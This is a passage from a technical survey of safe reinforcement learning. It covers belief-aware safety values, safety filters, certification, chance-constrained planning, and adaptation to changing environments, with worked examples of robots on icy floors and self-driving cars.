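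Under this plan, the robot turns back whenever the probe indicates ice, which happens 26% of the time. In almost a third of those cases, the strip is actually dry. After a "dry" result, the probability of ice is 0.02 / 0.74, or 2.7%, so the crossing also passes the 95% rule.

### A safety value for position and belief

In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li and colleagues express this reasoning as a general equation. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The information state is s = (x, b), where x is the physical state and b is the agent's belief about which task it faces. The safety value Q(s, u) is the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state if it takes action u now and then follows a given policy.

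For the safest possible policy, these values satisfy a Bellman equation, which links the value of a state to the values of the states that may follow it:

Q(s, u) = g(s) × Σ P(o | s, u) V(s′)

V(s) = the largest Q(s, u) over all actions u.

Here g(s) is 1 if the current state is safe and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every observation o the agent might make next, and s′ pairs the new physical state with the belief that Bayes' rule gives after o. A filter that treats the belief as final would keep the old belief in s′.

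The same recursion, with a fixed policy in place of the maximum, gives the ice plan a value of 0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 1 = 0.98. The first term covers crossing after a "dry" result, and the second covers retreating safely after an "ice" result. The safest policy is to turn back without testing, which has a value of 1. The safety value therefore gives the agent no reason to cross, and only limits what the agent may do to earn reward.

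When a robot has no safe place to wait, planning for what it will learn raises the best safety value it can achieve. Suppose the robot must leave a landing by one of two ramps and knows that exactly one is icy, but not which. Without a test, its best chance of staying safe is 50%. If it can probe one ramp first, its chance rises to 90%.

### Survival to a random horizon

The equation is awkward to solve by repeated updates, because it can have more than one solution. Setting every value to zero satisfies it, for instance, whatever the environment. Li and colleagues therefore add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

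Q(s, u) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ g(s) × Σ P(o | s, u) V(s′).

Each update now multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to a single solution. If the episode is assumed to end after each step with probability 1 − γ, this discounted value is the probability that the agent commits no violation before the end. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value of any fixed policy approaches its probability of staying safe forever.

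A designer who sets a limit on the discounted value has to choose γ to match the length of the mission. If a robot has a 1% chance of a violation at every step, its probability of staying safe forever is zero. Its discounted value is about 50% with γ = 0.99, which gives an imaginary episode of about 100 steps, and about 9% with γ = 0.999. Distant dangers have little effect on the discounted value. With γ = 0.99, a fall that is certain to happen 500 steps from now still leaves a value of 99.3%.

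### The ISDAC algorithm

Li and colleagues' practical algorithm, Information Safety Dual Actor-Critic (ISDAC), replaces the exact belief with a latent-context encoder like PEARL's. It trains two pairs of networks. In each pair, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates their value. One pair seeks reward and the other seeks safety. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. Draw a latent context from the encoder's Gaussian.
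2. Let the reward-seeking actor propose an action.
3. If the safety critic gives that action a value below 1 − δ, use the safety actor's action instead.
4. Act, and add the new observation to the encoder's input.

Training also penalizes the reward-seeking actor for proposing actions below the limit, so that the filter has less to correct. After deployment, the networks stay fixed and only the context changes.

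The tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and compared ISDAC with PEARL and with PEARL-Lagrangian, which adds a limit on expected cost. In the first test, the runner had to find out whether it should run forwards or backwards. It earned more reward for going faster, but had to keep its speed from exceeding 6.0. In the second, it had to match a hidden target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5, so about half of the possible targets were above the speed limit. The second test had 100 training tasks and 30 new ones.

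PEARL earned high rewards but often broke the limits. PEARL-Lagrangian broke them less often, but its violations stayed well above zero. ISDAC had almost no violations and still earned competitive rewards. It performed about as well as PEARL when the target speed was under the limit, and it earned less reward on faster targets because it stayed within the limit. Each result comes from three training runs. Li and colleagues left out three other safe meta-learning methods because they could not get satisfactory results from them with the same amount of experience.

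These results support the safety critic more than planning with beliefs. Only the reward differed between tasks, while the speed limit and the robot's physics stayed the same, so the safest action in a given physical state did not depend on what the robot believed. A test in which the hidden feature was grip or load would have shown more about planning with beliefs.

ISDAC also omits part of the theory. When it trains its safety critic, it evaluates the next state with the same latent context as the present one. The update therefore lacks the term that made the ice plan acceptable, which accounts for what the agent will learn from the next observation. The critic also receives a single draw from the belief, so it has no direct measure of the belief's uncertainty.

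### If the floor can change during the episode

Li and colleagues' equations assume that the task is drawn once and stays fixed until the episode ends. To allow for a change partway through, the belief needs an extra step before each observation:

b⁻(z′) = Σ T(z′ | z) b(z)

new b(z′) ∝ P(o | x, u, z′) × b⁻(z′).

T(z′ | z) is the probability that environment z turns into environment z′ before the next step. If the environment never changes, b⁻ equals b and the update reduces to the fixed-task update. The hazard-rate update for stored models of known environments is one example of the general form. The planner in *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) also uses an update of this form, for hidden states that change over time.

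The Bellman equation keeps its form, but it now uses observation probabilities computed from b⁻ and a next state s′ computed with the new update. The discounted version still has a single solution because the next information state depends only on the current one and the action.

The extra step makes test results go out of date. Suppose a dry strip has a 1% chance of freezing at each step, and ice never melts. After a "dry" result, the probability of ice is 2.7%. Five steps later it is 7.5%, so the 95% rule blocks the crossing. To satisfy the rule, the robot has to start crossing within two steps of the test. A planner that includes T can calculate this limit before the robot leaves, and will have it probe from close to the strip.

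The undiscounted value may also fail to distinguish careful policies from reckless ones. If every step carries some minimum chance of a change that makes failure unavoidable, the probability of staying safe forever is zero under every policy. In a changing environment, the random horizon therefore helps make policies comparable, as well as making computation easier.

### People who mislead the robot

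Unlike ice, people react to the robot, and a person may act to keep it uncertain. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) plan for this possibility in *Deception Game*. In their main example, a self-driving car approaches someone crossing the road, who may be on foot or on a Segway. A pedestrian can move across the road at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, while a Segway rider can reach 8 metres per second but only in one direction.

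The car keeps a probability for each type of person it might face. It guards against every movement that could be made by any type with a probability of at least ε, which was 0.2 in the example. If the probability of a Segway falls below 0.2, the car can stop allowing for a speed of 8 metres per second, but it allows for that speed again if the probability rises back to 0.2. The method assumes that, whatever the person does next, at least one type that allows it already has a probability of ε or more. Hu and colleagues call this assumption the inference hypothesis.

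Leaving out the car's destination, the safety value satisfies

V(x, b) = min{ margin(x), max over the car's actions of min over the person's plausible actions of V(x′, b′) }.

The margin is negative in a collision. The value is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the car plays its best and the person plays the worst moves that the belief allows. Because b′ appears on the right-hand side, both sides also plan for how their moves will change the belief. The person can mix movements typical of the two types to stay ambiguous, and the car can manoeuvre to make the person reveal more. In one simulated run, the person alternated between the two kinds of movement for over four seconds. The car then steered left, the person's response showed that they were a pedestrian, and the car passed safely in front.

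If the inference hypothesis holds and V is exact, a car that starts where V is at least zero can always avoid a collision. Hu and colleagues could compute V accurately for a simplified five-dimensional version. In 1,000 trials, their policy had no failures and took 4.7 seconds on average. A policy that guarded against both types throughout also had no failures but took 6.3 seconds. A policy that acted only on the most probable type took 4.5 seconds but failed in 11% of trials.

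The full problem has 18 dimensions, because the car also keeps a belief about which of nine places the person is heading for. Hu and colleagues approximated V with reinforcement learning, which removes the guarantee. The table gives the share of 1,000 trials that ended in failure.

| Behaviour of the person | Car trusts the most probable type | Car drops types that are unlikely now | Car guards against all types | Deception Game |
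|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, within the inference hypothesis | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| Adversarial, free to break the hypothesis | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
| Adversarial, but ignores the car's belief | 5.2% | 1.5% | 7.4% | 1.0% |
| Walks to a goal with some randomness | 10.3% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

The belief-based policy depends heavily on the hypothesis. In the second row, where the person could violate it, this policy failed more than four times as often as the fully cautious policy, which guarded against everything. In the other rows, the belief-based policy had the fewest failures and was far more useful. The fully cautious policy failed or ran out of time in 54% to 85% of trials, depending on the person's behaviour. Its failures probably came from errors in the learned approximation, since the accurately computed version had none.

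Hu and colleagues also tried a belief from a neural network that predicts traffic, which brought the problem to 200 dimensions. The car slowed early for a driver who turned across its path, and it got through safely, while a car whose planner only replanned from each new prediction crashed. The main comparison covers a single intersection.

### Certifying a filter whose inference may fail

Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, takes the same pedestrian example and drops the assumption that the inference works. The method measures how often the learned filter fails in simulation and derives a limit from the count. It simulates N encounters that start where the learned value is above a threshold and counts the k that end in a violation. It then finds a failure rate ε so high that k or fewer violations would be very improbable:

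Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β, with i running from 0 to k.

The filter failed 438 times in 20,000 encounters of 10 seconds each. With confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most ε. For β = 0.00001, ε is 2.66%, so we can be 99.999% confident that at least 97.34% of encounters are safe.

Most of the failures occurred because the inference broke down, which happened in 475 encounters, 338 of which ended in a violation. Hu therefore trained a classifier on a million simulated starting points to predict where the inference would fail, and certified the filter only for the remaining starting points. Of 20,000 new encounters from this trusted region, 107 ended in failure, which raises the certified level to 99.21%. A much stricter threshold on the safety value, used without the classifier, reached only 98.7%.

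In a test, the classifier rejected 4.67% of starting points. In those cases the car must hand control to a human driver or switch to a more conservative filter, so the 99.21% applies only to encounters the system accepts. It also applies to each encounter separately, so at exactly that level a car would have a 55% chance of at least one violation in 100 independent encounters.

Hu says that the certificate covers the distribution of encounters in the simulation, with one fixed adversary, not every possible person. It also assumes that the actions of the car and the person do not alter that distribution. This is a strange assumption about an interaction, though Hu notes that it is standard in this kind of work. If people started to behave differently around self-driving cars, the simulations would have to be repeated.

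### Being able to get home

The idea that a safe plan should account for what the agent does not yet know predates these methods. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) calls a policy safe at level δ if an agent called back at a random moment can return home with probability at least δ, averaged over its belief. A rover that drives into a crater it cannot climb out of fails this test even if it is undamaged.

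They prove that deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. For the proof, they build an environment in which each passage is open only if a certain true-or-false variable has the right value. A way home can exist only if some assignment of the variables satisfies a logical formula, and finding such an assignment is a classic NP-hard problem.

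Planning with the average of the belief can be badly wrong, although it would be easy. Suppose the only way home is through a door that is either permanently locked or permanently open, with equal probability. An agent that keeps pushing the door has a 50% chance of never getting home, but in the average model it is sure to get home, because every push opens the door half the time.

Moldovan and Abbeel keep the average model but subtract a penalty for each uncertain transition. The resulting estimate never overstates the probability of return, so a plan that passes the safety test is safe under the agent's belief, although the test also rejects some safe plans. The agent first finds the best way to return under the penalized model, then plans as much exploration as the safety level allows. It repeats both calculations after each step.

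The main test simulated a rover on a map of 2 square kilometres of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5. Without a safety constraint, it soon got stuck in a crater and reduced its uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units of entropy. The reduction was 7,680 units at a safety level of 98% and 35,975 at 70%. A constraint based on the average model did as badly as no constraint. Planning took 5.9 seconds per step at the 98% level, compared with 1.6 without the constraint.

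This definition does not account for what the agent could learn on the way back, because the return policy depends only on the agent's position. If one of two ramps home is icy and the agent does not yet know which, the definition counts the trip as unsafe even if the agent could tell by looking. The terrain also stayed fixed. In a changing environment, a route that was open on the way out may have closed.

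### Limiting the risk of a whole plan

Chance-constrained belief planning looks ahead in the same way for ordinary tasks. The planner searches a tree of possible actions, observations and updated beliefs for the plan that earns the most reward while keeping the total probability of failure under a limit. In Moss and colleagues' ConstrainedZero, neural networks estimate the reward and the failure probability beyond the part of the tree that the search can reach.

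One of their tests resembles the ice probe. An agent that is unsure of its position must stop at a target, but its sensors work well only in a lit area some distance away. With a failure limit of 1%, it failed in one of 100 runs. With the same limit, it had no failures in 100 runs of an aircraft collision test, and with a 5% limit, it failed in 5% of runs on a carbon storage problem. A hundred runs are few for limits this low, since an agent with a true failure rate of 4% would have one failure or none about 9% of the time. The algorithm also doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold, because it relaxes the limit when no action satisfies it. But versions with a fixed limit did worse, failing in 66% of runs on the first test.

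A plan can meet a safety limit as a whole even though one of its later steps breaks that limit. If the ice probe were only 75% accurate, testing and then crossing only after a "dry" result would be exactly 95% safe, so the robot could set out. But after a "dry" result, the crossing would be only 92.3% safe, and the same 95% rule would block it, so the robot would have made the trip for nothing. For this reason, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, criticize planners that apply the constraint only at the start. Their method removes unsafe actions at every belief in the tree, so the plan includes only actions that the constraint will still permit when the robot reaches them.

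Averaging can also hide a bad outcome. A plan with an average risk of 5% may carry no risk after nine of ten equally likely observations and a 50% risk after the tenth. In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) instead set a minimum level of safety for each sequence of future beliefs, and a separate limit on how often a sequence may fall below it.

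### The price of foresight

The additional freedom requires a lot of computation. Describing the physical state of the car and the pedestrian takes seven numbers, and the belief adds eleven more. Hu puts the practical limit for exact grid methods at seven dimensions, so for almost any realistic belief the designer must use a learned approximation and give up the exact guarantee. Vahs and colleagues reduce the computation by training a separate information-gathering controller that a designer can reuse with different goals and safety filters.

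A filter that counts on a future test also needs a sound model of that test, in addition to a sound belief about the floor. Suppose the probe is 90% accurate on the frosty ice in the designer's trials but always reports "dry" on clear ice. If all the ice on the strip is clear, the robot will approach, test and cross with a calculated 98% chance of avoiding a fall, when the true chance is 80%. A filter that ignores future observations would have kept the robot off the strip.

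## Adapting the policy online without losing safety

After deployment, ISDAC and Adaptive Shielding keep their network weights fixed, and only the inferred context changes. A fixed network can still behave differently in different conditions. For example, the floor robot's policy might have learned in simulation to use a fast gait on dry floors and a slow one on wet floors. After deployment, its belief determines which gait it uses.

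An agent can also change the policy itself. It can switch to a policy planned with an updated model or prepared in advance, or it can keep training, so that each slip adjusts the network's weights. These options and a fixed network fail for different reasons. A fixed network fails if the belief is wrong or if training never covered the current conditions. Switching is dangerous if the agent is overconfident about the new policy's effects. Further training can erase safe behaviour the agent already had, even if its belief about the environment is correct.

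### Planning with an inferred context

CASRL is an early system that infers the context and plans under safety constraints. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, designed it for environments whose hidden properties change between episodes. It predicts the next state as the sum of two parts:

next state = prediction of a prior model + correction for the current context.

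The prior model comes from a simulator with normal conditions and ignores the context. The correction comes from a neural network that encodes the current episode's transitions as a Gaussian over a latent context, a form of approximate Bayesian inference. The weights stay fixed within an episode, but during the learning phase the correction network also trains on the new data after each episode.

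At each step, CASRL samples many action sequences and simulates their results up to 20 steps ahead. It subtracts a penalty for every step at which the predicted probability of an unsafe state exceeds a limit δ. The penalty is at least as large as the total reward an episode could bring, so no reward can make up for a predicted violation. CASRL ranks the sequences by the CVaR of their scores, takes the first action of the best one, and plans again.

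Chen and colleagues set δ to zero, so a single unsafe simulation triggers the penalty. Some risk can still go undetected because the number of simulations is limited. If the true probability of harm is 3%, 100 independent simulations will contain no harm about 5% of the time.

Early in an episode, the correction is based on very few transitions. CASRL therefore also applies the penalty to predictions from the prior model alone, so a plan has to look safe both with and without the correction. This gives some protection while the context is uncertain, but it can penalize the right action. For example, a drone in a steady crosswind has to steer towards one wall to fly straight down a corridor, but a prior model without wind predicts that the drone will hit that wall.

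A cautious agent collects few examples of danger, so its model is least accurate where mistakes matter most. CASRL always includes the unsafe transitions in a training batch among those the network must predict. This improved predictions in the unsafe region without making them worse elsewhere.

The tests used two simulated tasks and ten random seeds. In one, a cart had to swing up a pole within a limited range of angles, while the pole's length and both masses varied between episodes. In the other, a robot arm had to bring medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient, whose head moved at varying speeds. CASRL had fewer violations and higher returns than a method that retrained its network at every step. The extra check with the prior model reduced violations considerably, especially early in training, and lowered returns only slightly.

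The remaining violations on the cart occurred mostly with the lightest, heaviest, shortest and longest parts, which differed most from the prior model. With the robot arm, they occurred mostly when the patient's head moved forward quickly. Neither task changed during an episode, so the results do not show how long CASRL would keep using an outdated context after a spill.

### Tightening limits before a change

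CASRL can respond to new conditions only after it has observed some of their effects. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, adds a forecast. The system, FC-Goal, is for driving, and its context covers features such as traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise. It works in three stages:

1. An encoder turns the first transitions of an episode into a context vector.
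2. A second network forecasts the contexts of the next ten or more episodes. Conformal prediction puts a region around each forecast.
3. A third network predicts a cautious estimate of the car's clearance over the next few moments, and a filter checks possible manoeuvres against it.

The clearance is the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed. If the safe distance is 5 metres plus the distance the car travels in one second, it is 25 metres at 20 metres per second. A vehicle 32 metres away then leaves a clearance of 7 metres.

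The third network learns a low quantile of the clearance instead of its average. For the 5% quantile, training penalizes an overestimate 19 times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, so a well-trained network overestimates the clearance only about 5% of the time. The filter accepts a manoeuvre only if the predicted clearance stays above a margin throughout the forecast, even for unfavourable contexts in the conformal region. If no manoeuvre passes, the car uses a cautious fallback, such as braking in its lane.

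FC-Goal is not Bayesian in the sense of keeping a posterior over environments. Its error regions come from past forecast errors, and its theorem combines them with the quantiles. If α is the chance that the true context lies outside its region and q is the chance that a clearance falls below its predicted quantile, the car keeps its margin for n steps with probability at least

1 − α − nq.

With α = 5%, q = 1% and n = 10, this is 85%. For 100 steps, Tomashevskiy adds up the failure probabilities of ten such blocks, which gives 150% and therefore no guarantee. A 95% guarantee over 100 steps requires α + 10q to be at most 0.5%. Splitting that equally between α and 10q makes α 0.25%, and basic conformal prediction needs at least 399 past episodes for this. Those episodes would also have to be representative of the next one, which is hard to justify if the pattern of change itself changes.

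The published design also mixes two time scales. The filter pairs the clearance k steps ahead with the context k episodes ahead, although the context is supposed to stay fixed within an episode. The contexts of later episodes do not affect the next few seconds of the current one, so at best this pairing makes the filter more cautious.

The main test was a simulated highway merge with two standard learning algorithms and three random seeds. The table shows the results when the context had a 30% chance of changing after each episode.

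| Safety method | Collision rate | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed limits | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Limits based on the current context | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Forecast added, without conformal regions | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Full system | 0.21% | 11.73 |

Forecasting cut the collision rate by only about a quarter, while the conformal regions cut the remaining rate by 90%. One likely reason is that the changes were random. If a context lasts into the next episode 70% of the time, the best single guess is usually that nothing will change, and a forecaster can't do much better. Allowing for several possible contexts therefore helps more than predicting the most likely one. Forecasting should be more useful for regular changes, such as rush hour or a cleaning schedule.

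Without the safety layer, collisions became more common as the context changed more often. For one of the two algorithms, the rate rose from 5.6% with a fixed context to 19.1% when the context changed after half the episodes. With the layer, it stayed below 1%. On two road layouts outside the main test, the layer reduced collisions from 6.2% to 0.5% at an intersection and from 7.9% to 0.35% on a racetrack. A third result, for an open highway, is uncertain because its figures match the merging test's averages, which suggests a labelling error.

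Tomashevskiy's LILAC+, described in the first section, also tightens its limits in advance. It takes the limit per step explained there and divides it by

1 + a × predicted risk + b × excess speed of change,

where a and b are constants. If the two added terms are each 0.5, a limit of 0.1 per step falls to 0.05. The excess is zero unless the conditions are changing faster than the agent can safely adapt.

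In the strongest test of LILAC+, an unconstrained agent committed 165.10 violations on average, an agent with fixed limits committed 4.76, and the full system, which adapts its limits, committed 1.55. Their rewards were 177.56, 119.48 and 109.70, respectively. Fixed limits removed 97% of the violations. Adaptive limits removed two thirds of the rest, but the agent earned 8% less reward than with fixed limits. However, LILAC+ read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator. The test shows that adjusting the limits helps an agent that knows the current conditions, but a real car would have to infer them.

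### Refining a policy from a safe start

An agent can also start with a safe but slow policy and improve it as evidence accumulates. *ActSafe* (2024) presents a Bayesian method that learns a model of a fixed environment. The agent explores with policies that would improve the model, but only those whose pessimistic predicted cost is within the safety limit. With a cost budget of 5, a policy with a predicted cost of 3 and an error bar of 1.5 passes, while one with a predicted cost of 2 and an error bar of 4 does not. As the agent learns, the error bars shrink and more policies pass. If the environment changes, old data can make the error bars too narrow.

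*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) uses prepared policies and confidence bounds instead of a posterior. In simulation, its algorithm selects a set of representative tasks, finds a nearly optimal policy for each, and records each policy's expected reward and cost. It also finds one policy that meets the safety limit on every task with some margin.

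In the real environment, the agent does the following:

1. Pick the prepared policy with the highest predicted reward as the candidate.
2. At the start of each episode, use the candidate with probability w and the safe policy otherwise. At first, w is zero.
3. Compare the average reward and cost so far with the predictions for this mixture.
4. If the difference is larger than chance and modelling error can explain, discard the candidate and pick the next one. Otherwise, raise w once there is enough evidence.

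For a good candidate, w rises quickly towards 1. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture used during this rise meets the safety limit. The limit applies to the average over the random choice of policy, so individual episodes can still have a high cost. Suppose the limit is 5, the safe policy costs 3 and the candidate could cost 20. The agent may use the candidate in up to about 11.8% of episodes, because 0.882 × 3 + 0.118 × 20 ≈ 5. This is acceptable if the cost measures wear on a motor, but not if a cost of 20 means a fall down the stairs.

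The number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of the best is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

C / ( ξ² ε² (1 − γ)⁵ ).

Here ξ is the safe policy's margin, γ is the discount factor, and C is the number of tasks needed to cover most of the training distribution closely. Halving the margin at least quadruples the number of samples needed, because a safe policy close to its limit allows little exploration. Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest families of tasks.

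Whether the training phase reduces the number of samples needed depends on C. The best comparable method without training needs a number of samples proportional to |S|²|A|, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. This factor is 9,604 for a grid of 49 cells with four actions. The tasks counted by C must lie within ξε(1 − γ)³ of the tasks they cover, which is 0.0001 for ξ = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. If tasks differ in only one number, with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 600 tasks are enough to cover 95% of all tasks at that distance. But C grows exponentially with the number of properties that vary independently, so training may not save any samples for a robot with uncertain friction, load, wear and slope.

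The test environment was a seven-by-seven grid in which the agent sometimes moved in a random direction. The best route was a shortcut between two unsafe areas when there was little randomness, and a detour along the edge when there was more. The safe policy came from the most random version of the grid, since any policy that is safe there is also safe in the others. Over ten test tasks, the new algorithm and its three competitors all stayed within the cost limit, and the new algorithm had about half the regret of the best competitor.

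The proof assumes that the real task resembles those in training and never changes. If the floor gets wet after w has reached 0.99, the robot will use its dry-floor policy in 99 of 100 episodes until the test detects a mismatch with the predictions. With γ = 0.9, 10,000 planned episodes and a 5% error rate, the test needs about 2,700 episodes to detect a difference of 1 when values go up to 10. The robot then permanently discards the dry-floor policy, which it will need again once the floor dries.

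A changepoint detector could fix both problems by resetting w to zero and restoring the discarded policies. The safe policy would still work on the wet floor if the training tasks included wet floors. To use it as a backup in this way, the agent only has to detect that something changed, without identifying what.

### Learning that erases safe behaviour

If no prepared policy suits the new conditions, the agent may have to keep training. A neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so changing them to improve behaviour in one situation can make it worse in another. Researchers call a severe loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting, and a safe agent may lose the ability to stay within its safety limits this way.

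The speed limits in the robot tests by Coursey and colleagues show how this could happen. Their running robot repeatedly loses a leg and gets it back. It earns reward for speed but incurs a cost whenever it exceeds 3.21 metres per second. With a leg missing, the robot may have to push much harder to reach a good speed. If it keeps pushing that hard once the leg is back, it may break the limit it used to obey, even though the limit hasn't changed.

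Of the other two benchmarks, one uses a damaged multi-legged robot with a speed limit, and the other uses a robot arm that must not tip over a coffee mug. The arm's task changes every two million steps, and the sequence of tasks repeats once. The repetition tests whether the arm still handles the earlier tasks safely after it has learned the others.

These are the tests from the first section in which existing methods generally failed to combine safety with memory. They covered safe learning methods, continual learning methods, and combinations of the two. The agent doesn't need a belief about the environment because it is told of each change. The tests also limited only average cost, so a robot that must never exceed a limit faces a harder problem.

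One common defence against forgetting is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the earlier task, Fᵢ measures the weight's importance to that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one weight has an importance of 10 and another 0.1, moving the first away from its earlier value adds a hundred times as much penalty as moving the second by the same amount.

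The penalty protects old behaviour whether or not it is still safe. If the robot has to shorten its stride on a wet floor, EWC resists changes to the weights that produce its long dry-floor stride. If the measure of importance reflects only reward, training can also freely change a weight whose only effect was to keep the robot away from the stairs. Coursey and colleagues propose two variants for safe learning, Safe EWC and Cost-Fisher EWC, and report that such penalties only partly ease the conflict.

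Giving the policy the inferred context as an input can reduce the conflict, since the policy can then learn a long stride for dry floors and a short one for wet floors. But both strides still depend on shared weights, so a month of training on wet floors may also change what the agent does on dry ones.

### Checking an update before using it

A designer can go further than a penalty and restrict the agent to a region of weights that have passed a safety check on the old task. If a training update takes the weights outside this region, the system moves them back into it. This can protect against forgetting, because every policy the agent can reach is safe under the old conditions, but it doesn't ensure safety under the new ones.

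In the braking example from the section on safe sets, the robot can stop in time from any speed up to 1.73 metres per second on a dry floor. A check on the dry floor would therefore approve policies that drive at 1.5, but those policies hit the obstacle when the floor is wet, because the limit there is 1.1. If the dry-floor task also required a minimum speed of 1.2, no policy in the approved region would be safe on the wet floor, so training inside that region could never make the robot safe there.

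In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020), Chandak and colleagues forecast a proposed policy's performance by using logged data to estimate how well it would have performed in each past episode, then extrapolating the trend. The new policy replaces a trusted one only if a statistical test shows, with high confidence, that it will perform better in the coming episodes. The method is not Bayesian, and "safe" here means no worse than the trusted policy, so a hard limit on damage would need a separate test.

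A test based on a forecast can reject a policy that looks safe on average. Suppose a faster gait would have caused 2, 3, 4 and 5 slips on the last four days because the robot's wheels are wearing down. With a limit of 5 slips a day, the average of 3.5 looks acceptable. But if the trend continues, the gait will cause 6 slips tomorrow, so the test rejects it.

This works when change is smooth. A spill cannot be predicted from the slips of the previous four days, so a policy can pass the test in the evening and be unsafe in the morning. The test also takes time to gather evidence, and meanwhile the agent has to act with the old policy, which may no longer be safe either.

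### When change outruns adaptation

An agent that always adapts eventually can still do damage before it finishes adapting. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) proposes that an agent compare how fast conditions will change with how fast it can adapt, and restrict its actions in advance if it will be too slow.

The method encodes recent experience as a context vector and forecasts that vector ten updates ahead. The distance between the two vectors, A, measures how much the agent will have to adapt. The agent's capacity, C, comes from earlier training runs. The designer collects the changes after which the agent's violation rate came down to an acceptable level within a set time, and takes a chosen quantile of their sizes. The risk limit for each action is then

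limit = normal limit − λ × max(0, A/C − 1).

Suppose the normal limit is 0.20, λ is 0.1 and C is 2. A forecast change of 2 or less doesn't change the limit, while a change of 3 lowers it to 0.15. A shield replaces actions whose predicted risk is above the limit. The same ratio can also add a penalty for risky actions during training, so the policy learns to avoid them. The method isn't Bayesian, because it uses single estimates of the context and has no posterior.

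The capacity estimate can be too optimistic because it uses only changes from which the agent recovered. Suppose the agent recovers from all 100 changes of size 1 and from 50 of 100 changes of size 3. A third of the 150 recoveries followed changes of size 3, so the 80% quantile is 3. The method would then treat changes of size 3 as manageable, although the agent recovers from only half of them. A better estimate would use the fraction of changes of each size from which the agent recovers.

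Distance is also a poor measure of danger. A floor that dries may move the context vector as far as a floor that gets wet. The method would then restrict the robot equally in both cases, though only the wet floor makes walking more dangerous.

The test again used highway merging, with four versions of the agent and ten random seeds. The table gives the share of steps with a violation.

| Version | First 1,000 steps after a change | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a change | Worst 1,000 steps in a row |
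|---|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 6.9% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Training penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

The combined version had the fewest violations in the first 1,000 steps. Its 95% confidence interval does not overlap with the unprotected agent's, but it does overlap with the interval for the shield alone, which did better on the other two measures. The test therefore gives little evidence that adding the training penalty to the shield helped.

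This set-up makes recovery from a change hard to judge, because the traffic conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step. The 1,000 steps after one change therefore contained about 500 others, which may be why the unprotected agent did equally badly early and late. Such frequent changes probably also left the forecaster little to predict ten updates ahead.

Two rows of the table, the training penalty alone and the shield alone, also conflict with the paper's definitions. The first column averages over stretches of 1,000 steps, and the last column gives the worst such stretch in the whole run, so the last column should be at least as high as the first. In both rows it is lower. Either the two columns come from different data or at least one contains an error.

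The paper does not analyse how well the agents did their task, so some of the reduction in violations may have come from driving more timidly. A clearer test would change the conditions once, hold them fixed until the agent recovers, and record the violations and lost reward during recovery. Repeating the test with changes of different sizes would show whether the ratio A/C predicts which ones the agent can handle.

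## What can be guaranteed when the environment changes

Even an agent that adapted instantly would face some risk when the environment changes, because it has to act once before it can observe anything new. No learning method can remove this minimum risk, and slow adaptation adds further risk.

### The last step before the evidence

Suppose two identical robots have taken the same 98 safe steps in identical buildings. Just before the next step, somebody spills water in the second building. A policy can depend only on what the robot has observed, and both robots have observed the same things, so they choose the same action, or choose among actions with the same probabilities if the policy is random, however good their models are.

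Let p(a) be the chance that action a causes harm if the floor has not changed, q(a) the chance if it has just changed, and H the hazard rate. The risk of the next step is

(1 − H) p(a) + H q(a) ≥ H × (the smallest q(a) among the available actions).

Suppose the hazard rate is 1/100 and every available action has at least a 30% chance of causing harm on a newly changed floor. The chance of harm at each step is then at least 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. More dry-floor data would not lower this bound, because the data would only improve the estimate of p(a), which is not in the bound. Over 100 steps, the floor has a 63% chance of changing at least once, so the chance of harm is at least 0.63 × 0.3, or 19%.

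The bound falls to zero if some action is harmless on both floors. But the robot doesn't know which step will follow a change, so it must always choose such actions. The robot that never drove faster than 1.1 metres per second did this, since it could stop in time on a dry or wet floor. A backup that the robot uses only after an alarm starts protecting it at the second step after a change.

The first observation after the change may not settle the matter either, since the robot slips on only 30% of its wet steps.

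A safety guarantee for a changing environment therefore needs at least one of the following:

- **Bounded change.** If no action's risk can rise by more than one percentage point between steps, an action with a 1% risk has at most a 2% risk just after a change.
- **A trusted hazard rate.** This does not protect the robot, but it lets the designer calculate the remaining risk and decide whether to accept it. At 1/1000, the minimum in the example is 0.03% per step.
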